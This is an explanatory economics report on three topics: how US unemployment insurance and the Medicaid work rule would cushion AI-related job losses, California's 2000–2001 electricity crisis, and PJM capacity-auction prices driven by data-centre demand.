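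Benefit levels and bargaining coordination remained important in more of Bertola's tests than the other rules did. Since more coordination was associated with lower unemployment, the results don't support removing labour-market rules in general. Blanchard recommends protecting workers instead of particular jobs, with generous benefits for people willing to train and accept available work.

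## AI job losses and American unemployment and health insurance

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, and AI has so far caused few measurable job losses. If those losses grow, the harm will depend heavily on two kinds of insurance tied to work. Unemployment benefits go to people who have recently earned enough wages, and most people under 65 get health insurance through an employer. Most unemployed Americans receive no unemployment benefits, which is nearly the reverse of the problem in Europe in the 1980s, when generous benefits probably kept some people out of work for longer.

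### What the job figures show

The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell by a tenth of a percentage point, because about 178,000 people left the labour force and people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The labour force has shrunk by 1 million in a year, so some economists think employers have run out of people to hire. But hourly pay rose only 3% over the year, less than prices, which is hard to explain if workers are scarce.

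Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals across the US in a normal month. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The count may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway and found convenient to blame on AI. Monthly cuts blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

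Goldman also estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Data centres have raised construction employment to 319,000 above its usual trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a much larger estimate, published in November by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, and attribute the gap to hires that companies never made. The Regulatory Review's *Post-Pandemic Reforms to Unemployment Insurance* reports that Federal Reserve economists found a similar pattern across the whole economy. Unemployment has risen since mid-2023 mainly because fewer job seekers find work, and layoffs explain little of the rise.

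AI probably caused only part of the 1.5 million gap. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. Their trend is based on years when the labour force was growing, so it predicts too many jobs now that the labour force is shrinking.

Data on entry-level workers give more direct evidence of AI's effect on jobs. In industries where AI is widespread, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the rest of the economy. Stanford researchers found in August that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level (Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*).

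Broader studies find much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official pay records up to 2024 and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2%. Research Barr reviewed in February found that companies using AI mostly moved people to other tasks and hired elsewhere. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues mostly saw no effect either. In August, Goldman's own economists still considered the damage "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

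These findings fit together if AI has reduced hiring in a few occupations, mostly of young people, by too little to show up in national totals. But many of the reassuring studies use data from 2025 or earlier, when AI models were much weaker, so they can't rule out larger losses soon.

### How unemployment insurance works

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal rules and pays for it with a tax on employers. A person generally qualifies if she lost her job through no fault of her own, is looking for another and earned enough during a *base period*, usually about a year that ended a few months before she applied. The weekly payment is a share of her past wages, up to a maximum. For most of the past fifty years, states paid benefits for up to 26 weeks.

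The table shows what a worker with steady pay of $60,000 a year, or $1,154 a week, could collect. It is calculated from the rules in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

| State | Weekly benefit | Most weeks payable | Total | Wages per worker that the employer pays tax on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 12 | $3,300 | $7,000 |
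| North Carolina | $350 | 12 | $4,200 | $34,200 |
| California | $450 | 26 | $11,700 | $7,000 |
| Washington | $577 | 26 | $15,002 | $78,200 |
| Texas | $600 | 26 | $15,600 | $9,000 |

Both Florida and North Carolina pay unemployment benefits for longer when state unemployment is high. North Carolina used to pay up to $535 a week for up to 26 weeks. It cut both limits in 2013, largely to repay money it had borrowed for benefits after the financial crisis. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, says research shows that such cuts reduce the number of people receiving benefits without raising employment.

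Only about 25% of unemployed people in the United States receive unemployment benefits, according to CBPP's *Unemployment Insurance System Unprepared for Another Recession*. Benefits replace less than 40% of wages on average.

The earnings rule excludes people who were never hired into a regular job. Suppose a graduate in Florida earned $6,000 at a summer job, all in one calendar quarter, and then finds that companies no longer advertise the junior jobs she trained for. She would get no benefits, because Florida requires wages in at least two quarters and total wages of at least one and a half times those in the highest quarter, which for her would be $9,000. A freelance designer whose clients switch to AI tools would also get none, because no employer paid unemployment tax on his earnings.

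The unemployment insurance tax may push companies to shrink in ways that leave people uninsured, because most states charge an employer more when its former staff claim benefits. A company may face a higher rate if it lays off ten people, but not if it leaves ten vacancies unfilled.

### Extended benefits and state trust funds

A permanent federal programme adds 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. The basic trigger uses the *insured unemployment rate*, the number of people claiming regular state benefits as a share of the jobs covered by the system. This rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. In early July 2026 the highest rate was 2.6%, in New Jersey and Puerto Rico, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

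This trigger is poor at detecting AI job losses because it doesn't count people who never qualified for benefits or whose benefits have run out. A state that stops paying after 12 weeks therefore removes the long-term unemployed from the figure that determines whether they get more help. Some states also use the ordinary unemployment rate, which includes these people, and extend benefits when it is at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in one of the previous two years. A state where unemployment rose to 8% and stayed there would therefore usually lose its extension after about two years, even though jobs were no easier to find. This matters for AI because the job losses might build up gradually and last.

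Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment. State rules are one reason. The shortage of new jobs is probably another, since graduates looking for their first job can't claim benefits.

Each state pays unemployment benefits from its own trust fund. When the fund runs out, the state borrows from the US Treasury, and if it doesn't repay within two or three years, employers there pay a higher federal tax. California still owed about $20 billion from the pandemic at the start of 2026. It taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, at no more than 6.2%, so an employer pays at most $434 per worker per year, which is less than one week of the maximum benefit, $450. A white-collar slump would quickly empty a fund with so little coming in per worker.

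In practice, Congress has been the real safeguard, extending benefits temporarily in nearly every recession for 70 years (CBPP). During the pandemic it went much further and also covered freelancers and people with little work history. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026) recounts that weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million and nearly every state's computer system crashed. Criminals stole benefits with fake claims, and support lapsed several times while politicians argued. The programmes still paid $850 billion to 53 million people, and the economy recovered quickly. But according to Equitable Growth, up to 90% of unemployed people in California received benefits, compared with only 25% in Florida.

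Congress acts when a recession is obvious. If AI replaced office workers while profits and output kept growing, there might be no recession to respond to. Lawmakers would also have less room to borrow than in 2020.

### Health insurance and the Medicaid work rule

During the Second World War, the government limited pay rises but let employers compete for workers by offering health insurance. It later confirmed that this cover was tax-free, so companies kept offering it, and more than 150 million Americans now have it. An employee who loses her job can usually keep the plan for 18 months, but she has to pay the whole premium plus a 2% fee. At average 2025 premiums, a single person paid about $790 a month, up from about $120 as an employee.

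The main alternative for people with low incomes is Medicaid, public health insurance run by the states. Forty states and the District of Columbia have expanded it to cover nearly all adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty line. In 2026, that limit is $22,025 a year for a single person.

Under the budget law of July 2025, most adults covered by the Medicaid expansion will have to show 80 hours a month of work, community service or approved training, or be in education at least half-time, to keep their cover from 1 January 2027. A monthly income of at least $580, equal to 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts. General job-search programmes do not, so someone could spend 40 hours a week applying for jobs and still fail the requirement (Families USA, *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women and people whose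 health prevents them from complying are exempt.

Medicaid's work requirement applies in 44 states, counting the District of Columbia and three that never fully expanded Medicaid (KFF, *Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). Nebraska planned to start in May 2026, Montana in July and Iowa in December, according to a survey of state officials in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026). The federal government expects the rule to reduce enrolment by about 2.3 million people (Mondaq, *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*). The exemptions are narrower in the June 2026 regulation than in the law, according to Manatt's *CMS' Medicaid Work Requirements Rule*.

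Lawmakers included an exception for places with few jobs. A state may excuse people in a county where unemployment is at least 8%, or one and a half times the national rate if that is lower. With national unemployment at 4%, a county qualifies at 6%. But if AI raised unemployment to 7% everywhere, the threshold would be 8% and hardly any county would qualify. The exception helps much more when a factory closes in one town than when office jobs disappear nationwide. Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Oklahoma said in the survey that they would not offer it.

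### A year without work in North Carolina

Suppose a single 42-year-old woman in Raleigh earns $60,000 a year in a marketing department. Her employer replaces her team with AI tools and lays her off, without severance pay, on 29 January 2027. She immediately applies for unemployment benefits and Medicaid. The table is based on the assumption that the January 2026 benefit rules still apply.

| 2027 | Income | Health insurance |
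|---|---|---|
| January | $5,000 in wages | Her employer's plan |
| February | $1,050 in benefits, after an unpaid first week | Medicaid |
| March | $1,400 | Medicaid |
| April | $1,400 | Medicaid |
| May | $350, then nothing | Medicaid |
| June and July | Nothing | Medicaid |
| August | Nothing | The state checks whether she met the work rule |
| Autumn | Nothing | None, if she fails the check |

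She qualifies for Medicaid in February because her benefits are below the monthly limit of about $1,835. Like most states, North Carolina would probably check only the month before she applies, and she worked in January.

The August check is harder to predict. The law refers to monthly income, not wages, so if the state counts unemployment pay, the $1,400 she received in March qualifies her for that month. Most states plan to require only one qualifying month between checks, and in those states she would not need to qualify again until early 2028. If unemployment pay does not count, she needs to have worked, volunteered or trained for 80 hours in one of the months between checks, and be able to prove it. Many people could do this, but proving it can be difficult. When Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, about 18,000 people lost their insurance within months, although researchers found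 that most people subject to the rule were already working enough or exempt.

Failing the check also bars her from subsidies for private insurance, but her $9,200 income for the year is already too low to qualify, since the subsidies start at about $16,000. In Florida, which has not expanded Medicaid, she would have had neither Medicaid nor subsidies from the start.

### How much harm the rules would add

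A twelve-week limit on unemployment benefits does limited harm when jobs are easy to find. The median spell of unemployment was eight weeks in 2023 and has since risen to more than ten. Goldman's economists estimate that people now take about five weeks longer to find work after losing a job to AI, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). In North Carolina, benefits end 13 weeks after the layoff, counting the unpaid first week, so they last through a ten-week search but not a fifteen-week one. The state's rule has not changed since 2023, but it does more harm now that the job market is slower.

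Lower benefits would hurt these families more than they would hurt the economy as a whole. If a million people like the woman in Raleigh were out of work for a year, they would receive $11.4 billion less in benefits under North Carolina's rules than under Texas's. For 6 million people, the gap would be $68 billion, about 0.2% of GDP, which is too small to cause a depression by itself. The added harm would be unpaid medical bills, missed mortgage payments and people taking the first job they find, even if it fits them badly.

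*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes a scenario, one of three from the AI developer Anthropic, in which a fifth of white-collar jobs disappear in four years. By the Burning Glass count, that would be more than 6 million jobs.

### Taxes that favour machines

American tax law makes it cheaper to replace workers with equipment and software by taxing labour more heavily. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that taxes took more than 25% of the return to labour in the 2010s. Taxes on the return to equipment and software were about 10%, and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

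Suppose a company pays a worker $60,000. It also owes 7.65% in payroll tax, so she costs $64,590 before benefits. If an AI service does her job for $63,000, the company saves money by switching. But if she can produce $60,000 of output elsewhere, the country is $3,000 poorer, because the AI service uses $63,000 of resources to free up $60,000 of labor. This is the same kind of loss as in Harry Johnson's tariff example.

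The 2025 budget law widened the gap by permanently letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their profits in the year they buy it. That rule had been expiring in stages. With a 21% tax on profits, a company that spends $10,000 on chips saves $2,100 in tax that year. If the chips bring in $10,500 a year later, the company owes $2,205, which is the $2,100 plus 5% interest. At a 5% interest rate, the tax on an investment that earns just 5% is therefore effectively zero, and it falls below zero if the company borrows the money and deducts the interest.

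These rules probably matter less for AI than for factory robots, because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. If the cost of doing a task with AI halves every year, a payroll tax of 7.65% makes companies switch less than six weeks sooner, and even a 30% advantage makes them switch only about four and a half months sooner. Raising taxes on equipment would also discourage purchases that make workers more productive. Payroll taxes pay for pensions, hospital care for the elderly and unemployment benefits, so a more serious effect may be that these programmes gradually lose revenue as companies replace wages with AI services.

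### Proposals for reform

Evermore argues in a National Employment Law Project paper that Congress should repair unemployment insurance before an emergency. A bill from Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet and Representative Don Beyer would raise benefits, require every state to offer them for at least 26 weeks, and extend them automatically when unemployment rises. Earlier versions also included a $250 weekly allowance for job seekers who don't qualify for ordinary benefits, which could help the graduate in Florida.

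Cost is the obvious objection. At roughly $480 a week, close to the recent national average, 14 more weeks of benefits for a million people would cost about $6.7 billion. That is affordable, and the extra weeks would cost little if few people lose their jobs. Higher payments and the new allowance would cost much more, because they would also go to people unemployed for ordinary reasons. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the advocacy group NELP, says that every dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. That is plausible in a slump, but with inflation near 4%, some of the extra spending would only raise prices.

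Longer benefits can also slow the return to work. A 1990 American study found that each extra week of benefits lengthened unemployment by about a sixth to a fifth of a week. At that rate, extending benefits from 12 weeks to 26 would add two to three weeks to a typical claimant's search. Ljungqvist and Sargent's warning about skilled workers who refuse lower-paid jobs applies less in the United States than in Europe, since a benefit of $350 a week is less than half of what the woman in Raleigh would earn even in a $40,000 job.

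*Wage insurance* avoids this problem by paying people who accept lower-paid jobs. A federal scheme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to imports replaced half of the lost pay for two years, up to $10,000. Someone who went from $60,000 to $44,000 would have reached the limit after 15 months. Economists compared people just above and below the age cut-off and found that eligible workers were noticeably more likely to have jobs in the following two years. The scheme stopped taking new applicants in 2022. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find any job, and employers might offer lower pay if they knew the government would make up part of the difference.

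Other proposals would make AI layoffs easier to see. Large employers already have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make them report job cuts and unfilled posts that result from AI. But companies may not give useful answers. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether automation contributed to each mass layoff, and hardly any said yes in the first year.

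Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, thinks the government should prioritize using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services over making cash payments, because workers gain bargaining power when employers compete for them. This would help people who were never hired, but the government would have to find them work that others value and that they can do.

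Many economists expect the change to be slow enough for workers to adapt. McKinsey, a consultancy, estimates in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) that about 11 million Americans may need to move out of declining occupations over the next decade. That is about 1.1 million a year, while American employers hire about 60 million people a year. But only one in seven of the 11 million could move with little or no retraining. Barr expects the disruption to be painful but fairly short, though he calls the record of efforts to help workers through such changes "not encouraging". Even if displacement is slow, the woman in Raleigh would still run out of benefits after 13 weeks.

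### Short-time work in Germany

Germany tries to prevent layoffs by paying people whose employers cut their hours. If a worker with take-home pay of €3,000 a month goes to half time, her employer pays her about €1,500. The state replaces 60% of the lost €1,500, or €900, and 67% if she has children. She keeps her job and her health insurance. Her insurance would continue even if she became unemployed, because the employment agency would pay the contributions.

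In 2009 German output fell by more than 5%, but unemployment hardly rose. About 1.5 million people were on short-time work at the peak. The short-time work scheme was only part of the reason unemployment stayed low, since many firms also let staff use up overtime they had saved in better years.

Many American states have similar programmes, but few employers use them. Michigan expanded its programme in July 2026, and companies can now join if they cut hours by as little as 10%, according to Michigan UIA's *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026).

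Short-time work suits firms whose orders have fallen temporarily. A study of Italy's scheme by Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that it saved jobs during the slump after 2008, but the gains faded when the payments stopped, and it kept some workers in weak firms when stronger ones could have hired them. Short-time work could help an insurer that needs a year to retrain its staff to work with AI, but it would only delay layoffs at a call centre whose customers now talk to software.

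## California's half-reformed electricity market, 2000–2001

California's spending on wholesale electricity rose more than fourfold between the summers of 1999 and 2000, while the law froze most customers' prices. Within months, the state's two largest utilities could not pay their bills. Many people blamed the fast-growing internet, but computers probably used too little electricity to matter much. The crisis is one of the clearest cases of market rules multiplying the harm from ordinary shocks.

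### Free wholesale prices and frozen bills

Power plants sell electricity to utilities at the wholesale price, which can change every hour. Utilities resell it at the retail price, which a state regulator usually sets to cover the utilities' costs. Traders measure electricity in megawatt-hours (MWh), and a Californian household uses about one MWh every two months.

Until the late 1990s, three private utilities owned most of California's power plants and power lines. Their prices were among the highest in the country, partly because of costly nuclear plants and long contracts the state had made them sign with small producers. Industrial customers demanded change. In 1996 lawmakers responded with a reform that was unrelated to computers and influenced by a British reform of 1990. It let power plants sell at market prices and let customers choose their supplier.

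The same law froze retail prices for up to four years, with a 10% cut for households and small businesses. The freeze was supposed to help the utilities, because everyone expected wholesale prices to fall well below the frozen price, and the utilities could use the difference to pay off old investments. According to *California's Electricity Crisis* (Joskow, 2001), nobody raised the possibility that wholesale prices might rise above the frozen price. After delivery costs, the freeze left the utilities about $65 to pay for each MWh they bought.

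Four features of the reform made this dangerous. First, regulators ordered the two largest utilities to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants in the state so that they could not dominate the new market, and all three utilities sold all of theirs. They kept their nuclear plants and dams but had to buy much of the power they needed on hot afternoons.

The utilities also had to buy electricity in daily and hourly markets, where every seller received the price of the most expensive plant needed in that hour. Fixed-price contracts lasting several years would have protected them. The utilities asked for permission to sign such contracts early in 1999, but the state's Public Utilities Commission first refused and then allowed only a few kinds. Its earlier long-term contracts had turned out expensive, which may explain its caution.

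Finally, the utilities could not pass on higher costs. Customers accounting for only about 12% of demand had moved to new suppliers, so the utilities still had to serve the rest at the frozen price. Their customers had no reason to use less when power became scarce.

For two years these flaws did little harm, though Joskow calls the arrangements "an accident waiting to happen". He estimates that the flaws raised wholesale prices by perhaps 15%, but prices stayed near the $25 to $30 that planners had expected.

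### The shocks of 2000

The table combines Joskow's figures for demand and imports with prices from the economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak.

| Hourly average | August 1999 | August 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 29,055 megawatts | 31,104 megawatts |
| Imports from other states and countries | 6,358 megawatts | 1,578 megawatts |
| Wholesale price per MWh | $32 | $166 |

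Hot weather and a growing economy raised demand, but imports fell by more than twice as much as demand rose. Rivers in the Northwest were low, so there was less hydropower to sell, and neighbouring states needed more of their own power. Together, these changes meant plants inside California had to supply about 6,800 megawatts more than a year earlier.

Most of the plants that could do so burned gas, and the price of gas had risen from roughly $2.50 to $6 per thousand cubic feet. An older plant burns about 10,000 cubic feet to make one MWh, so its fuel cost went from $25 to $60. Around Los Angeles, plants also needed permits to emit nitrogen oxides. Their price rose nearly tenfold between April and September, adding another $30 to $40 per MWh.

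The reform was partly responsible for California's shortage of power plants. The state had added no generating capacity since the early 1990s, at first because it had too much and then because investors waited while politicians argued about the new rules. Once the rules were settled, developers applied to build many plants, but getting one approved and built took about seven years in California and three in Texas, according to Salon (2001).

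### From high prices to blackouts

A utility that bought power at $120 per MWh and resold it at $65 lost $55 on every MWh. In September 2000 the two largest utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, asked the commission to end the retail price freeze, and it refused. San Diego's utility had paid off its old investments by the end of 1999, so its retail prices could follow the market. Bills there roughly doubled in the summer of 2000, and public anger led the legislature to cap them.

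Officials expected relief in the autumn, when demand falls. Instead, an unusual number of power plants went out of service. Between November and the following May, as much as 15,000 megawatts was unavailable, about 35% of the capacity in the area and twice the normal amount. Owners said they had worn out their equipment over the summer or were installing pollution controls. State officials suspected some of them of shutting plants to raise prices. Some traders did try this. In a recording from January 2001, a trader at the energy company Enron asks staff at a Nevada plant to find a reason to shut down.

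By mid-December the wholesale price was close to $400, and the utilities were losing about $50 million a day. Their unpaid wholesale costs had reached about $12 billion by the end of the year. Power suppliers then stopped selling to them for fear of not being paid. The rate freeze thus helped cause blackouts as well as losses, because it ruined the main buyers' credit.

Grid operators cut power to one district after another on several days between January and May 2001. The largest blackout, in March, affected 1.5 million customers. PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 6 April. The state began buying power for the utilities in January and had spent about $10 billion by August. It also signed contracts worth about $60 billion, some lasting twenty years.

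There were no blackouts that summer, although forecasters had expected hundreds of hours of them. Gas became cheaper, broken plants returned to service, the first new plants opened and federal regulators capped wholesale prices across the West. Californians had also begun to use less power in February, before retail prices rose by about 40% in June. By late August wholesale prices had returned to their pre-crisis level. The state's new contracts cost about $100 per MWh on average, roughly three times the market price, but they had helped because the utilities now bought little power from day to day.

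Christopher Weare estimated in *The California Electricity Crisis* (2003) that the crisis cost $40 billion to $45 billion, or about 3.5% of the state's annual output. Most of that was extra spending on energy, and the rest came from blackouts and slower growth. Much of the money Californians lost went to power and gas companies, many of them in other states, so the loss to the whole country was smaller.

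### Costs, scarcity and market power

A power company has *market power* when it can raise the price by selling less. In an invented example, a company owns ten 300-megawatt plants that make electricity for $60 per MWh. With every plant running, the market price is $70 and the company earns 3,000 × $10 = $30,000 an hour. If it shuts one, a more expensive plant elsewhere replaces it and the price rises to $100. The company then earns 2,700 × $40 = $108,000 an hour.

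If a company with ten plants had already sold the output of nine at a fixed price, only the tenth would earn the market price, and shutting it would gain the company nothing. Long contracts therefore protect buyers by fixing their price and by removing most of the sellers' reason to hold back power.

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated how much of the spending came from market power. They calculated each gas-fired plant's running cost from its fuel use, maintenance and pollution permits, and ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive. For each hour, they took total demand and subtracted the power from nuclear plants, dams, wind and imports. The running cost of the last gas plant needed to supply the remainder is the price a competitive market would have set. They repeated this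 100 times for each hour with different simulated plant breakdowns, and compared the average with the actual price.

| June to October, $ billion | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the power efficiently | 0.95 | 2.43 | 21% |
| Profits in a competitive market | 0.71 | 2.10 | 20% |
| Market power | 0.38 | 4.45 | 59% |
| Total spending | 2.04 | 8.98 | 100% |

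The second row shows the effect of scarcity. When an expensive plant sets the price, cheaper plants earn more even if no one withholds power.

In the winters before the crisis, when supply was plentiful, the method attributed only about 2% of spending to market power. If it had missed some large cost, that share would have been much higher. But the market-power row also includes the effects of confusion and mistakes by sellers and market operators. Joskow and Edward Kahn attributed about a third of the wholesale price between June and September 2000 to market power. Borenstein and colleagues' comparable figure is about half of spending, over a slightly longer period.

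The 59% also partly reflects the weather. For any given demand on the gas plants, sellers behaved much as they had in 1998 and 1999. But average late-summer demand on those plants rose from 5,690 megawatts in 1999 to 10,007 in 2000, so in many more hours buyers could not meet their needs without a particular company. Scarcity increased sellers' market power, but a shortage of the same size would have cost buyers much less under better rules.

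Joskow blames the market's design, bad luck and slow officials. He thinks state and federal regulators could have made the crisis much smaller by acting in September 2000. Wolak puts more blame on federal regulators, arguing in *Lessons from the California Electricity Crisis* (2003) that they let a solvable problem become a disaster. *California's Electricity Crisis: A Market Apart?* points out that other electricity markets also had tight supplies, flawed designs and greedy sellers without a comparable collapse. Only California lacked long-term supply arrangements. Their absence is the most convincing explanation of the high prices, though the retail price freeze made the utilities insolvent.

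### Did the internet use up the power?

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that each book bought over the internet required burning a lump of coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) begins with their article and records the argument that followed. Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and that all computing used 13%, and predicted that the share would reach half within a decade. *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001), in American Scientist, recounts how these figures spread widely during the blackouts, often without a source.

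Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had already checked them. In *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements and found that his total for the internet was about eight times too high, which would make the true share about 1%. For example, Mills assumed that a computer and monitor used 1,000 watts, when they used 150 to 200. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) put the share for all office, telephone and network equipment at about 3%, including the electricity needed to make it.

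National statistics also support Koomey. Electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year afterwards, as the internet took off. Mills's prediction was also wrong. Data centres used only about 2% of American electricity in 2010, though their share has grown a lot since.

California had more computer companies than most states, so computing may have used a larger share of electricity there than it did nationally. If computing used 6% of the state's electricity, twice the national estimate, and its electricity use grew by a fifth in a year, that growth would have added about 350 megawatts to average demand in August 2000. This is 5% of the 6,800 megawatts that the state's plants had to make up.

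The technology boom also made Californians richer, and richer people use more electricity. Demand was about 5% higher in the first four months of 2000 than a year earlier, before the hot weather. If the boom caused half of this growth, it added about 700 megawatts, only a tenth of the extra load. In a tight market even that could have raised prices noticeably. But in 1988 California's energy commission had forecast a higher peak demand for 2000 than actually occurred, according to a newspaper story on NANOG (2001), a mailing list for network engineers. Having planned for this much demand, the state should have been able to supply it.

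### Utilities outside the reform

Every western state faced the same shortage. The Congressional Budget Office's *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (2001) cites rising demand and lost hydropower across the region. But no other western state had restructured its electricity industry, and utilities elsewhere mostly supplied their customers from their own plants at regulated prices.

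Los Angeles's city-owned utility stayed out of the reform and kept its plants, so it had no blackouts and could sell spare power to the rest of the state. Seattle's city utility relied on dams, so it had to buy expensive power when the rivers ran low. It raised its prices several times in 2001, by more than half in total, and borrowed heavily, but it kept paying its suppliers.

Neither comparison is perfect, because city councils control both utilities and can change prices without a regulator's permission, and Los Angeles profited from the high prices that the rest of California was paying. Good rules didn't prevent all the harm either. Many aluminium smelters in the Northwest closed because their electricity was worth more than their metal. But utilities with their own plants or the freedom to raise prices mostly stayed in business.

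### The amplification

By a rough calculation from Borenstein and colleagues' figures, electricity spending in the summer of 1999 would have been $1.66 billion in a competitive market. The shocks alone would have raised it by $2.87 billion, to $4.53 billion. The market rules alone added $0.38 billion, through the market power of 1999. Together, the shocks and the rules raised spending by $7.32 billion from the $1.66 billion baseline.

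amplification = 7.32 − 2.87 − 0.38 = $4.07 billion

This is more than half of the extra spending in those five months. It is too high in one respect, because it assumes better rules would have removed all market power. It also measures what buyers paid, and most of that was a transfer to sellers. Borenstein and colleagues estimate that running the wrong plants wasted only about $350 million in the summer of 2000. But the calculation stops in October, so it leaves out the utilities' collapse, the blackouts and the expensive contracts. The amplification over the whole crisis was probably several times larger.

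Very little of it involved computing. If computing and the boom around it supplied a tenth of the extra load, their proportional share of the amplification would be about $400 million. The same rules would have failed in a hot, dry year even without the internet.

The rules would also have been easy to change. In 1847 two British ministers lifted the limit on banknotes with a letter, and California's commission could have raised retail prices by order in September 2000. Governor Gray Davis said during the crisis that he could have solved it in twenty minutes if he had been willing to raise prices. But the reaction in San Diego had just shown how voters would respond to higher prices. The delay saved customers money for a few months, but they paid for it through their bills for years.

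## Data centres and the rules of the PJM electricity market

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, from New Jersey to Chicago. It decides which power plants run, plans new power lines and buys promises of future supply, but owns no plants itself. Those promises cost $2.2 billion for the year that began in June 2024 and $14.7 billion for the next, largely because PJM expected many new data centres. Most utilities in PJM can pass the cost on, so their customers pay it, whereas in California a price freeze left the utilities with the losses.

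### How a capacity auction works

A power plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days earns little from selling electricity. PJM therefore pays plants to be available, whether or not they run. It buys this availability in a *capacity auction*, normally about three years ahead.

PJM starts by forecasting the year's highest demand, adding demand from the data centres that local utilities expect. For the year from June 2028, the forecast was 165,954 megawatts, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

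PJM then sets a reserve, because plants break down and forecasts go wrong. A computer model simulates 40,300 years of weather and breakdowns to find the reserve that would leave customers short on only one day in ten years. That reserve is currently 20% on top of peak demand. PJM counts each plant by what it will probably deliver in an emergency, so a 100-megawatt battery that lasts eight hours might count as 70 megawatts. The requirement for 2028/29 was 156,013 of these *accredited* megawatts.

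Owners then offer their capacity at the lowest price they would accept, and nearly all existing plants have to take part. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Most customers can't say what they would pay to avoid a blackout, so PJM draws a demand curve for them. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, says the price is highest when supply is 99% of the requirement or less, then falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. Every plant PJM accepts gets the same price, even if its owner asked for far less.

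Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small grid requires 1,000 megawatts, its plants can supply 1,015 megawatts cheaply, and the highest price on the curve is $600 per megawatt per day. A new data centre then raises the requirement by 20 megawatts.

| | Before | After | After, with a $325 price cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, megawatts | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Supply, megawatts | 1,015 | 1,015 | 1,015 |
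| Supply as share of requirement | 101.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Price per megawatt per day | $300 | $539 | $325 |
| Bill per day | $304,500 | $547,000 | $330,000 |

Without the cap, a 2% increase in demand raises the bill by 80%. The data centre pays only about 2% of the new bill. Everyone else pays 76% more than before, and the money goes to existing plants because nobody has built a new one.

### The July 2026 auction

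The real figures follow the same pattern. The table comes from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and each year starts in June.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Reserve bought | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
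| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

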